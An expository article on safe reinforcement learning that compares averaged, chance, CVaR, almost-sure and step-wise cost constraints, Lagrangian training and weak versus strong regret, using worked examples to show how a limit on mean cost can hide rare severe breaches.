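# Averaged, per-episode and worst-case safety constraints: what each one promises and what an average can hide

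## What counts as a violation, and what can be averaged

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a task by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores how well the system does the task, and a training algorithm changes the system's behaviour to raise that number. Safe reinforcement learning adds a safety constraint, which requires some measure of harm to stay within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising applications, and training language models to avoid toxic or discriminatory answers as an emerging one.

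A constraint on harm must specify how to add harm up. Suppose a warehouse robot makes fifty trips, hits a shelf hard on one of them and touches nothing on the other 49. The robot may satisfy a limit on average damage per trip and still fail a limit on damage in any single trip. Researchers use "safe" for both limits and for several others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that different papers on safe reinforcement learning solve different problems in practice, and its own list of safety notions ranges from budgets for average cost to states that a system must never enter.

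### Policy, episode, cost and budget

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. An episode is one complete run of the system, such as one driving task or one answered prompt. The same policy can produce different episodes because the surroundings vary and the policy itself may be random. Cost is a number that measures undesirable behaviour. The system incurs a cost, possibly zero, at each step, and the cost of an episode is the sum over its steps. The budget, d, is the largest cost that a constraint allows.

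Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In their locomotion tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. An episode's cost is therefore the number of steps in which the robot went too fast, and it does not measure how far the robot exceeded the threshold. An episode is in breach if its cost is more than 25. An episode with a cost of 10 has a surplus of 15, the amount by which it stays below the budget.

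Keeping cost separate from reward lets a designer specify an acceptable level of safety directly, instead of guessing what penalty for each unsafe act would produce it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* gives the example of a car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be more profitable than careful driving. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that nobody can check beforehand which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe system, and too large a one may yield a system that learns nothing.

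Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there produces an unsafe system just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues respond with a conjecture that a list of prohibitions should carry over from task to task better than a reward does, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The objection still limits everything that follows, because a harm that the cost function scores as zero won't count, however the costs are added up.

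The standard mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to the next state; those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget. With R for the total reward of an episode, C for its total cost and E for the average over all the episodes that a policy might produce, the problem reads:

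maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Ray and colleagues note that researchers have used other constraints instead of this one within the same framework, including limits on the probability of a high cost and on costs in the worst share of outcomes.

### The levels at which violations add up

The lowest level is the step. A limit on the total over steps lets safe steps offset unsafe ones, so a robot with a budget of 25 may break the speed limit for 25 steps in a row. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on the total cost, the mean cost per step and the cost at a single moment. Many definitions also discount later costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ just below one. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same violation at the start. Discounting is mathematically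 convenient but an odd way to describe safety. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) drops the discount from its constraint on the probability of high cost, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. Tetteh and Fleming likewise evaluate finished policies on undiscounted totals, although the training algorithms they test use discounted ones.

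The next level up is the set of episodes that one policy produces. A rule can be strict at one level and average at another. One rule in the survey by Wachi and colleagues sets a limit for every step but applies it to the expected cost of that step. If the limit at step 10 is 0.1, a robot complies even if it incurs a cost of 1 at that step in one episode out of ten, provided it incurs 0 in the other nine. Costs are averaged across episodes but not across steps. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) has this structure, since it presents its subject as full compliance at each time step but then aims for compliance in expectation. A rule can also do the reverse, requiring every episode to stay within a total cost of 25 but allowing any distribution of that cost across steps.

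Costs can also be averaged over training. In each training round, a learning system runs its current policy once and then updates it, and the early policies may do real damage if training takes place outside a simulator. Ray and colleagues therefore report two safety figures for each algorithm, the constraint satisfaction of the final policy and the average cost over the whole of training, neither of which determines the other. Averaging over rounds also lets one policy's low cost offset another's high cost. If the limit is 25, a round with an expected cost of 35 followed by one with an expected cost of 15 meets it on average, although the first policy violated even the average constraint. According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms built on episode totals usually aim to reach the required safety only once learning has converged, while those built on limits for single steps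 typically try to guarantee it during training too.

With language models, an episode is usually one answered prompt, and an evaluator can average over prompts, attempts or users. An average over prompts depends on the composition of the dataset. A model that answers 990 harmless questions safely and ten dangerous ones unsafely has a violation rate of 1%, and the evaluator could nearly halve that rate by doubling the number of harmless questions. An average over attempts reflects the model's randomness, since the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. If one answer in a hundred to a given prompt is unsafe, and the attempts are independent, a person who submits it a hundred times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of receiving at least one unsafe answer. An average over users can hide how unsafe answers are distributed among them. In a service with 1,000 equally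 active users, a rate of one unsafe answer in 1,000 could mean that every user occasionally receives one, or that one user receives only unsafe answers and the others receive none.

### Five constraints in symbols

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven formulations, some based on expected values and others on probabilities. Four of the five definitions here have a counterpart among the seven. The exception is the limit on the worst share of episodes, which a later survey, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), groups with limits on the variance of cost.

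The average constraint is the one already given:

E[C] ≤ d.

The constraint E[C] ≤ d is equivalent to E[C − d] ≤ 0. C − d is positive for an episode in breach and negative for an episode with a surplus, so surpluses cancel breaches in the average. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) avoids this cancellation by counting only the positive excess at each step, so safe steps never reduce the total.

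A chance constraint limits how often a breach occurs:

P(C > d) ≤ δ,

where P stands for probability and δ is the tolerated share, say 5%. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, argue for this form in applications such as energy systems, because a limit on expected cost does not directly control the probability of rare and very costly episodes. The chance constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues is slightly different. It has no cost budget, and limits instead the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a constraint of that type to keep a small drone from colliding with obstacles.

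A chance constraint also limits an average. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as a limit on the expected value of an indicator, which equals 1 when an episode breaches the budget and 0 otherwise. It differs from an averaged constraint in what is averaged. With the indicator, an episode far below budget counts the same as one just within it, and a huge breach counts the same as a tiny one.

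Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, restores the size of the breach. It is the average cost of the worst stated share of episodes, and the constraint reads:

CVaR(α) ≤ d,

where α is the share, such as 0.1 for the worst 10%. The exact definition, in the form that Tetteh and Fleming use, is

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1,

where q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. In words: line the episodes up by cost, take the top α of the line and average it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed a way to minimise this quantity for investment portfolios, and finance has kept a different labelling, in which the worst 10% goes with the level 0.90. The share works like a dial. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) records, CVaR equals the ordinary mean when α is 1, rises as α shrinks,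 and approaches the maximum cost as α goes to zero.

The almost-sure constraint requires every episode to comply:

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

"Almost surely" is the mathematician's term for "with probability one". It excludes any breach with a positive probability, however small.

The step-by-step constraint goes down one level. Writing cₜ for the cost at step t and ℓₜ for the limit at that step, it requires

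P(cₜ ≤ ℓₜ) = 1 for every step t.

The limit may stay the same throughout or change along the way, as a speed limit does during a drive. Whether a policy can meet such a requirement depends on the environment. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict compliance at every step impractical in stochastic environments, because the cost at each step is random and may have no upper bound. It requires compliance with high probability instead.

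### Three policies under one budget

Three example policies each have a budget of 25, and 100 episodes are assumed to represent each policy exactly, so there is no sampling error. Policy A has a cost of 24 in every episode. Policy B, an example from Tetteh and Fleming, has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Policy C has a cost of 20 in 99 episodes and 400 in one.

| Policy | Mean cost | Share of episodes in breach | Average of the worst 10% | Maximum |
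|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 24 every time | 24 | 0% | 24 | 24 |
| B: 0 in 90 episodes, 100 in ten | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| C: 20 in 99 episodes, 400 in one | 23.8 | 1% | 58 | 400 |

All three satisfy the average constraint. B is by far the safest on the mean and A the least safe, but A ranks first in every other column. B comes last on the share of episodes in breach and on the worst-10% average, and C comes last on the maximum.

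B satisfies the average constraint because its episodes under budget offset those over it. Its ten breaches exceed the budget by 75 each, 750 in all, and its other 90 episodes fall short of it by 25 each, 2,250 in all, so the signed total is −1,500. C's single breach exceeds the budget by 375, but its other 99 episodes are each 5 under, 495 in all, so C passes by 120. The cost of C's bad episode could rise to 520 before the mean reached the limit. Lower costs in the ordinary episodes would allow an even higher cost in the bad one, up to 2,500 if the ordinary episodes had zero cost.

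Whether A is the safer policy, and whether the mean is a bad measure, depends on what the cost represents. Over 100 episodes, A has a total cost of 2,400 and B only 1,000. If the cost represents something that accumulates, such as wear on a machine, an operator has good reason to prefer B. That preference is much harder to defend if a cost of 100 in one episode means an injured person.

The parameters matter almost as much as the type of constraint. A chance constraint with δ at 10% admits all three policies, but one with δ at 5% rejects B and admits C, whose worst episode has four times the cost of B's. CVaR is also sensitive to the share of episodes it averages over. Over the worst 5% of episodes, B averages 100 and C averages 96, so B looks slightly worse. Over the worst 4%, B still averages 100 but C averages 115. An evaluator who reports only one of these shares has therefore chosen,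 perhaps without noticing, which policy appears more dangerous.

### Which constraints imply which

At the same budget d, the almost-sure constraint implies the CVaR constraint, and the CVaR constraint implies the average constraint. If no episode's cost exceeds d, then the average cost of the worst episodes can't exceed d either, whatever share of episodes that average covers. The average cost of the worst 10% is at least as large as the average cost of all episodes, so if it is within d, the overall average is too.

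Neither implication holds in reverse. Policy B has a mean of 10 and a worst-10% average of 100, so it meets the average constraint but fails the CVaR constraint. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in one meets the CVaR constraint, because its worst ten episodes average only 10, but that one episode reaches four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming likewise note that their own criterion, tail safety, is stricter than a limit on the mean but does not require every episode to comply.

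The chance constraint stands a little to the side of this chain. CVaR implies it, provided that δ is set equal to α. If more than 10% of episodes were in breach, the worst 10% would consist entirely of breaches, and their average would have to exceed d. The converse fails, as Policy C shows with its 1% of breaches and its worst-10% average of 58. Tangri and Calliess go one step further and use a condition stricter still, based on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a breach from nothing but the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost:

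P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²), for μ < d.

The bound holds for any distribution, which makes it very cautious. For Policy C it gives 99.9%, when the true figure is 1%.

Meeting the chance constraint does not imply meeting the average constraint, or the reverse. A policy with a cost of 26 in 95 of 100 episodes and 0 in the other five has a mean of 24.7, which is within the limit, but it breaches the limit in 95% of episodes. If the bad episode of Policy C cost 4,000 instead of 400, the share of episodes in breach would stay at 1%, but the mean would rise to 59.8, above the limit. Mestres and colleagues state the general result that the two formulations are not equivalent, and add that a suitable choice of cost can make a limit on the expected value imply a limit on the probability.

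The proof in the survey by Wachi and colleagues shows how. Suppose the constraint limits the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability of being in one, and that sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps. A policy with an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore enters the unsafe region in at most 5% of episodes. This constraint is again conservative. A policy that enters the region in 1% of episodes and then stays for 100 steps has an expected count of one, twenty times the limit of 0.05, so it would fail. The limit also has to be as small as the tolerated probability, because a limit of 25 unsafe steps gives no useful bound on the probability of having any.

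How the step-by-step constraint relates to the others depends on its limits. A fixed limit of 1 per step, over 1,000 steps, is compatible with an episode cost of 1,000, and an episode budget of 25 is compatible with a single step that costs 25. Neither implies the other. But a limit that changes with the system's spending can reproduce an episode budget exactly. Let bₜ be the budget that remains before step t, so that b₁ = d and

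bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ.

A robot that has accumulated a cost of 20 against its episode limit of 25 has 5 left, and each later step may cost no more than what then remains. Since costs are never negative, the episode total stays within 25 if and only if every step stays within the remaining allowance. The almost-sure constraint on whole episodes is therefore a special case of the step-by-step constraint. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use this method to build a general formulation and note that it does not cover limits on expected cost, CVaR constraints or chance constraints. The remaining allowance is tracked within a single episode, whereas under those three constraints, whether an episode over the limit is acceptable depends on the policy's other episodes.

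## The case for limiting average cost

An average constraint lets a low-cost episode offset a high-cost one. This is the right rule when all episodes draw on a common supply. A delivery company that buys fuel for its whole fleet pays for the year's total, so a trip that burns four times the usual amount does no special harm if other trips burn less. A strict limit on every trip would force vehicles to abandon long detours even in a year with plenty of fuel.

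The mean also predicts such totals well. Policy B in the earlier comparison has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so its mean cost is 10 and its standard deviation is 30. Over 10,000 independent episodes, its total cost has an expected value of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000. The total therefore typically differs from its expected value by about 3%, even though the cost varies widely between episodes.

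Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, motivate their work partly with costs of this kind, such as time and energy. They also mention a robot that must not run out of battery, which is a less convincing case for an average limit. If the robot recharges before every trip, charge left over from one trip cannot help it when it runs out on another. Wear raises the same difficulty because, although abrasion adds up over many trips, a single overload may snap an axle. Injuries to different people are harder still to average, because whether care towards one person can offset harm to another is an ethical question.

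### Why an average is easy to optimise

Much of the appeal of the average constraint is practical. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward: both add up a number over steps and then average over episodes. For any weight λ, therefore,

E[R] − λE[C] = E[R − λC].

A designer who knows the right λ can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. Wachi and colleagues cite this compatibility with reward as one reason that limiting expected cumulative cost is popular. In their table of representative algorithms, 22 of 46 entries use this formulation, and no other formulation has more than eight.

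If the environment is small and fully known, the designer doesn't even need trial and error. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times per episode that a policy takes action a in state s. Researchers call the whole collection of these numbers an occupancy measure. The expected cost is then

E[C] = sum over all s and a of x(s,a) × c(s,a),

where c(s,a) is the cost of that action in that state, and expected reward has the same form. The numbers x(s,a) must also be consistent with one another, because a system can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there, but that requirement is a linear equation too. What remains is to maximise one linear function subject to linear constraints. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman with showing that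 a linear program yields the optimal policy. To read the policy off the solution, one divides x(s,a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of choosing a there.

A limit on the probability of exceeding an episode budget generally has no such form, because whether a step makes an episode exceed the budget depends on the cost already accumulated, which x(s,a) does not include.

The linear program has one unknown for every pair of state and action, so it is impractical for a robot with a camera, whose possible states are practically unlimited. The weight λ can still be used in such systems. To see why, suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The safe route earns a reward of 6 at no cost, and the fast route earns 10 at a cost of 100. With a budget of 25, the robot cannot always take the fast route, but it can choose at random before each trip, taking the fast route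 a quarter of the time. Its expected cost is then 25 and its expected reward is 7. Each extra unit of budget raises the expected reward by 0.04, until the budget reaches 100 and the robot can take the fast route every time.

This kind of coin toss is possible in any environment. If one policy is best for a budget of 10 and another for a budget of 40, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected cost of at most 25 and an expected reward equal to the average of theirs. The graph of best achievable reward against budget therefore never bends upwards, so extra budget brings constant or diminishing returns. For a graph of this shape, the slope at the chosen budget can serve as the penalty per unit of cost, which is 0.04 for the robot.

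Paternain and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the Lagrangian, which is the reward with a priced constraint attached:

L(policy, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

For any λ of zero or more, the largest value of L over all policies is at least as high as the best reward under the constraint, because the second term never lowers L for a policy that complies. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the best reward under the constraint. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). In the robot example, both routes give L = 7 at λ = 0.04, which equals the best reward under the constraint.

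Altman had already shown, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that the gap vanishes between the corresponding linear programs. Paternain and colleagues work with continuous states and actions and extend the result to neural networks. If a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the loss from using it is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't satisfy this assumption, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a single bell curve over steering angles can't represent a policy that steers left or right but never straight ahead.

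The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only the range of a transition probability and wants the policy to perform well under the worst value in that range. In this example, the duality gap can be positive, but it is zero when the range contains only one value.

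### How Lagrangian training works

In practice nobody knows the right price in advance, so the training algorithm has to find it. Lagrangian training treats λ, the multiplier, as a number to adjust alongside the policy. Each turn has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record their rewards and costs.
2. Compute the average cost of the batch, m.
3. Replace λ by λ + η(m − d), or by zero if the result is negative, where η is a small step size.
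4. Adjust the policy to increase the average of R − λC, then start again.

With a budget of 25 and η = 0.001, an average cost of 35 raises the multiplier by 0.01, say from 0.04 to 0.05. Each unit of cost then takes 0.05 off the reward instead of 0.04, and the policy shifts towards lower-cost behaviour. An average cost of 15 would lower the multiplier by the same amount and let the policy take more risk.

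*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains why such a simple rule can work. The upper bound from the dual problem is a convex function of λ, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The slope of the bound at any λ is the budget minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ, so the update only requires measuring that average.

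Paternain and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with two bridges between start and goal. The shorter path crossed an unsafe bridge, and the constraint required the agent to stay off it with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly at each value of λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they instead used a single approximate learning step, which is closer to how people train large networks, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. With a very coarse representation of the grid, however, it could not learn a successful policy.

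Even with the right multiplier, ordinary reinforcement learning may not find a policy that meets the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that, apart from finding the multipliers, the constrained problem is no harder than the ordinary one, but the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows why a fixed multiplier isn't enough. At λ = 0.04, the delivery robot's two routes have the same penalised reward, 6 for the safe one and 10 − 4 for the fast one. An algorithm that maximises penalised reward may settle on either route or any mixture of the two, and only some of those choices meet the budget. A slightly lower multiplier makes the fast route always better and a slightly higher one makes the safe route always better, which is one reason policies can oscillate during training.

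Lagrangian training can also miss very high costs in individual episodes, because the multiplier depends only on the mean cost. Suppose one policy has a cost of 24 in every episode, while another has a cost of 0 in 76 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other 24. Both have a mean of 24, so both lower the multiplier by 0.001, although nearly a quarter of the second policy's episodes have a cost four times the budget. The policy update doesn't correct this, because it penalizes every unit of cost equally, whether it is the hundredth unit in a disastrous episode or the first in a good one.

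Rare breaches are also a problem because the algorithm estimates the mean from a limited batch. Policy C had a cost of 20 in 99% of episodes and 400 in the remaining 1%. A batch of 20 episodes has an 18% chance of including an episode with a cost of 400. In the other 82% of batches, the measured average is 20, so the multiplier falls.

### How mean cost became the usual score

Much of current practice comes from two pieces of work. In one of them, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted the constraint to hold throughout training, not just at the end. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy only slightly at each update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among nearby policies whose estimated average cost is within the limit. They used it to train networks with thousands of parameters on simulated locomotion tasks.

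CPO also comes with a theoretical guarantee for each update. If J is the new policy's expected discounted cost, then

J ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how far the policy may move in one update. Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy resumes. The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. And even a tight version would limit only the mean, since J is an expected value.

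The second source is Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments that Ray and colleagues released with baseline results. To their surprise, CPO did poorly there compared with Lagrangian methods. OpenAI's published results plotted average reward per episode and average total cost per episode, and that pair of curves became the standard way to present a safe reinforcement learning algorithm.

Reporting only the mean cost follows naturally from the training objective, but evaluators can report more. Ray and colleagues cite earlier work that counted how many times a system entered an undesired state. Evaluators already need the cost of every episode to compute the mean, so they could report the share of episodes that exceeded the limit without additional runs. That share would be especially informative in Safety Gym, where the layout of obstacles changes at random between episodes and some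 layouts may be much harder than others.

### What a limit on the mean guarantees

An average constraint does promise something about single episodes, provided that costs are never negative. Suppose a share p of episodes cost at least t each. Even if all the others cost nothing, the mean is at least p × t. If the mean is no higher than d, then p cannot exceed d/t. This is Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ t) ≤ E[C]/t ≤ d/t.

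With an average-cost budget of 25, at most half of all episodes can reach a cost of 50, a quarter can reach 100, and 2.5% can reach 1,000. A robot in Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks could therefore exceed the speed limit at all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty and still comply. The budget barely limits how often small breaches happen. Costs in those tasks are whole numbers, so the smallest breach is a cost of 26, and up to 25 in 26 episodes (96%) can be in breach.

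The guarantee weakens further if safe behaviour can earn a negative cost, as it can with the learned cost scores of Safe RLHF, a method for training language models. Suppose that no episode costs less than −B and that the mean must not exceed zero. Adding B to every cost makes all of them non-negative and gives them a mean of at most B. Markov's inequality then yields

P(C ≥ t) ≤ B/(B + t).

For B = 10 and t = 5, the bound is two thirds. A policy can reach it with a cost of 5 in two thirds of its episodes and −10 in the rest, for a mean of zero. If the lowest possible cost is −100 instead of −10, the bound rises to 95%. The lower the cost of a very safe episode can be, the more unsafe episodes it can offset. If the cost has no lower bound, a policy can meet a limit on the mean with a share of episodes at or above t that is arbitrarily close to 100%.

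The bound for non-negative costs is a special case of this one. Subtracting the budget of 25 from every cost gives signed differences no lower than −25, so B = 25. An episode that costs 100 is 75 over budget, so the bound is 25/(25 + 75), which is again a quarter.

### When the best policy is a lottery

Maximising reward under a limit on average cost can push a policy to the worst case that Markov's inequality allows, so we can't assume that real policies will rarely come near it. The delivery robot's best policy under a budget of 25 takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips, at a cost of 100 each. A quarter is the largest share of trips that the inequality allows at that cost.

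Randomness of this kind is common in optimal policies under average constraints. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which every policy that always takes the same action in the same state does worse than one that randomises, and the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average cost, under standard conditions, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. With a single limit, following a fixed schedule can work as well as randomising. The robot could take the fast route on every fourth trip, which would make its high-cost trips predictable but no less frequent.

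Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, isolate the problem in an example with only two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. "Right" ends the episode. If expected damage must not exceed c, the best policy that ignores the past chooses left with probability

p = c/(1 + c).

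The expected number of left moves before the first right is p/(1 − p), which equals c, so the policy's average damage equals the full allowance. For c = 5, p is 5/6. The agent exceeds five units of damage whenever it chooses left six times in a row, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. One episode in six ends with no damage, while about 2.6% end with 20 units or more. In simulation, Castellano and colleagues found that damage varied widely between episodes.

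The agent could instead go left exactly five times and then right. Its expected reward and expected damage would both still be five, and no episode would exceed the limit. The two policies are equally good under the average constraint, but algorithms tend to find the lottery because going left exactly five times requires a memory of past damage. Achiam and colleagues, for instance, search only among policies that depend on the current state. They justify this by a theorem that, under mild conditions, such policies include an optimal one, which is correct for average constraints. But if damage must never exceed five, the only such policy that complies in this example is to go right immediately and get no reward.

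A designer could have good reasons to ban randomized policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and explainability, with autonomous driving as one case where a random decision would be hard to defend. But the post also shows that even checking whether there is a deterministic, memoryless policy that satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The proof of the zero duality gap also relies on mixing policies, so it can't be used to justify Lagrangian training under the ban.

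A better defence of the average constraint is that the problem lies in the choice of cost function. Ray and colleagues point out that suitable cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. If the cost is 1 for an episode in breach and 0 otherwise, as in the chance constraint, a limit of 0.01 on the average cost caps breaches at 1%. The training algorithm needs the running total as part of the state, but the mathematics of averages still applies. A limit of zero would even ban all breaches, but it would also remove most of the advantages of the average constraint. No policy can have a breach rate below zero, so none can satisfy the constraint with any margin, and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies. In Lagrangian training, the multiplier could never fall, because the average cost of a batch would never be below the limit.

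## The case against letting one training round pay for another

A system that learns outside a simulator can do damage long before training ends, so theorists also try to limit the total violation over all training rounds. They disagree about whether an unusually safe round should be allowed to reduce that total.

### Weak and strong regret

Let Jₖ be the expected cost of the policy that the system runs in training round k, d the budget and K the number of rounds. The two competing totals are

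weak regret = sum over k = 1, …, K of (Jₖ − d),

strong regret = sum over k = 1, …, K of max(0, Jₖ − d).

Weak regret adds up each round's expected cost minus the budget, so rounds below budget offset rounds above it, while strong regret adds up only the amounts over budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the policies alternate for 1,000 rounds between expected costs of 30 and 20. Weak regret is 500 × 5 − 500 × 5 = 0, and strong regret is 500 × 5 = 2,500. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pattern to show that an algorithm can have zero weak regret and still be unsafe in every second round.

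Theorists prove limits on how fast regret can grow with K. If it grows more slowly than K (sublinearly), the average violation per round shrinks towards zero. The usual target is growth in proportion to √K, so that a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times the regret. The alternating policies miss this target on the strong measure because they add 2.5 per round throughout training.

Reward regret, the shortfall in reward from the best policy that meets the constraint, also has a weak and a strong version. An unsafe policy often gets more reward than the best safe one, which makes its regret negative. Under the weak measures, the extra reward from unsafe rounds can therefore offset the reward lost in cautious rounds, and the safety margin in cautious rounds can offset the violations in unsafe ones.

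Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, object that a self-driving car cannot make up for earlier crashes by being overly safe later. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Offsetting is easier to defend for losses that add up, such as lost revenue. Efroni and colleagues describe conservative exploration methods, which run a trusted baseline policy to build up credit and then use it for experiments. A company may reasonably accept a bad week of sales if earlier credit covers it.

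### Why Lagrangian training oscillates

Standard Lagrangian training tends to produce exactly this kind of alternation. The delivery robot from the previous section shows why. Its safe route earns 6 at no cost and its fast route earns 10 at a cost of 100, so the fast route is better when the multiplier λ is below 0.04 and the safe route when it is above. Suppose the budget is again 25 and the algorithm finds the best policy for the current λ in every round, with a step size of 0.001:

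| Round | λ | Route | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | fast | 100 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 0.100 | safe | 0 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.075 | safe | 0 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.050 | safe | 0 | −0.025 |
| 5 | 0.025 | fast | 100 | +0.075 |

The cycle then repeats forever. Its average cost is 25 and its average reward is 7, the best any policy can achieve within the budget. Both weak regrets are therefore zero after every complete cycle. The strong regret for cost is 75 per cycle, or 18,750 over 1,000 rounds. A smaller step size would keep λ closer to 0.04, but the cost would still jump between 0 and 100.

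The average of the policies is therefore optimal, although no single policy is. A developer can achieve this average by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random before each trip. Theorists call this a mixture policy. If the developer keeps only the latest policy, the robot will take the fast route either always or never, depending on the round in which training stopped.

### From weak to strong guarantees

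Efroni and colleagues named the problem "error cancellations" in 2020. They proved a bound of about √K on strong regret for methods that solve a linear program in every round. (This bound and later ones omit logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the environment.) Because linear programs are impractical in large environments, they also analysed two Lagrangian methods. The dual method recomputes the best policy after each change in λ, as in the robot example, while the primal-dual method only takes a small step towards a better policy, which requires less computation. For both methods, they proved a √K bound only on weak regret, and they left open whether a strong guarantee was possible.

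Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave a partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their dual method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces a penalty proportional to the cost with one that grows quadratically as the cost rises. Under this penalty, mixing the delivery robot's two routes is better than using either route alone. If the robot knew the environment and again started from λ = 0.025, it would take the fast route on 40% of trips in the first round and on the optimal 25% from the second round on.

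The method achieves strong regret of about √K, but it needs a lot of computation. The square of an expected cost is not a sum over steps, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't handle the penalty directly, and the algorithm has to solve a series of ordinary problems in each round. The designer must also supply a policy already known to be strictly within budget, along with the size of its margin. The algorithm begins by running that policy repeatedly to gather data. Müller and colleagues consider this requirement realistic in many cases. For a race car that must stay on the track, a policy of driving very slowly would do.

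Müller and colleagues (2024) then gave the first efficient primal-dual method with sublinear strong regret. A strictly safe policy must exist, but the method doesn't need to be given one. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian, both scaled by a small number τ. One rewards the policy for randomness, measured as entropy, and the other is proportional to λ² and pulls the multiplier λ towards zero. The robot's choice then changes gradually with λ instead of flipping at 0.04. With τ = 1, the same starting point and the best policy for each λ, the robot's expected costs in the first six rounds are about 82, 2, 14, 33, 18 and 31, and the swings keep shrinking.

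The extra terms that provide this stability also change the problem, so the robot's expected cost settles at about 25.05, slightly over budget. A smaller τ reduces this error but slows convergence. The best compromise Müller and colleagues could prove gives strong regret of about K^0.93 for both reward and cost.

A bound on strong regret also limits the number of unsafe rounds. Each round that exceeds the budget by at least ε adds at least ε to the total, so

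number of such rounds ≤ strong regret / ε.

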